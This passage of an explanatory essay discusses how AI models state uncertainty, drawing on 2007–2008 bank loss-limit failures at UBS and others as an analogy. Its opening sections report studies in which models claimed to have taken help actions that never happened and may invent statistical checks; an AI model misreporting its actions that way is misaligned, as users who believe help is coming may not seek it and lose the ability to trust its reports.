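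The rates were far lower in violent disputes between partners. No model made such a claim when only one partner described the events, and the highest rate was 40 percent when both did. Lee attributes this to safety training that gives models clear guidance for domestic violence but not for bar fights. If Lee is right, developers could reduce the problem by stating the model's limits in its instructions.

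These figures include offers such as "I can help contact venue management", so they overstate how often models report a finished action that never happened. They also don't show how often models invent statistical checks. The incidents were fictional, so nobody came to harm. A real customer who believed help was coming might not call for it, a plausible but undocumented harm.

From the conversation alone, users probably can't tell these failures apart. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students could see that the always-wrong model was unreliable, but they rated the idea that it had made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) almost the same as the idea that it had instructions to mislead them (5.9).

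### Bank loss limits in 2007 and 2008

Banks set bounds on their daily trading losses, and in 2007 some of these failed far more often than they should have. Losses should exceed a 99 percent bound on two or three days a year, according to *Exceptions to the rule*, an article in the trade magazine *Risk*. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a correct bound would usually fail at most once. But in the third quarter of 2007, losses exceeded the 99 percent bound on 16 days at UBS and seven at Credit Suisse, according to FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter*. Bear Stearns used a 95 percent bound, which should have failed on about three days that quarter but failed on ten. Alexander Campbell writes in *The risk of value-at-risk* that the number of failures at leading banks "soared" in 2008.

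These were UBS's first failures since 1998. A correct 99 percent limit would have failed about 20 times over those years, though the clean record may have looked reassuring. The limits had been too cautious in calm markets and were then much too low in the crisis. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, found the same pattern at several large banks, with the failures in the crisis bunched together. A later version of the study, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017), found that the limits became too cautious again after the crisis.

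The crisis was only partly to blame. O'Brien and Szerszen also calculated limits with a standard statistical method that adjusts quickly when results become more volatile. During the crisis, those limits failed less often than the banks' own, and the failures did not cluster. Not every bank had the same problem, either. Tran and Tran studied seven large international banks in *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis* and found that some set their limits too high even during the crisis.

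The banks did discover these misses through daily backtesting, but by then they already held the risky investments. The Swiss banking regulator, SFBC (2008), found that UBS did not know the extent of its exposure to American subprime mortgages until August 2007. It blamed serious organisational weaknesses and criticised the bank's overconfidence in its risk controls. The failed limits were therefore only part of the problem and can't explain all of the bank's losses.

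A renovation service could make the same mistake. Its ranges would have a good record after several years of stable prices, but that record would be weak evidence of how they would perform if prices jumped.

### What to say when the bound is out of reach

If the homeowner asks for an estimate within 5 percent and the model can't provide one, a useful reply might be: "I can't estimate this bill to within 5 percent. Based on 19 past jobs, a 90 percent range is 66,000 to 134,000 dollars. An inspection behind the walls could narrow it." This declines the request, offers a bound the service can support, and identifies the missing information.

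Her decision determines which part matters most. If she is working out how much to borrow, the wider range may be all she needs. If she is about to sign a contract that leaves her only 5 percent to spare, the range doesn't help, and the model should tell her to get the inspection first. If the model has no past jobs to draw on, it should say that the range is its own untested judgement. It should also say plainly if it has not run a check she asked for.

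A common objection is that constant hedging also does harm. If a model adds the same warning to every answer, the warning can't help users tell good answers from bad ones, and they will probably learn to skip it. Until they do, it may put them off correct answers, since people in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues lost confidence whenever the model said it wasn't sure. Ranges that are too wide also cost money. If the pharmacy's model had put the top of its range at 150 doses, stocking that many would have cost about 253 dollars a week, slightly more than stocking too few.

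The objection is weaker against specific statements of uncertainty. Ranges made advice more persuasive in nearly all of Gaertig and Simmons's studies. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* reports a study of about 30 people. Those who could see how uncertain an AI was about identifying pills trusted it more by the end, but their average trust over the whole experiment was not significantly higher. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable statements of uncertainty improved trust, satisfaction and accuracy.

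Such warnings are hard to make reliable. The same paper found that most leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, were poor at expressing their uncertainty in words, although carefully designed prompts helped. Even a reliable warning may not tell users what to do if they know no more about the subject than the model does, so "have someone look at the wiring" is more useful to the homeowner than "I'm not sure".
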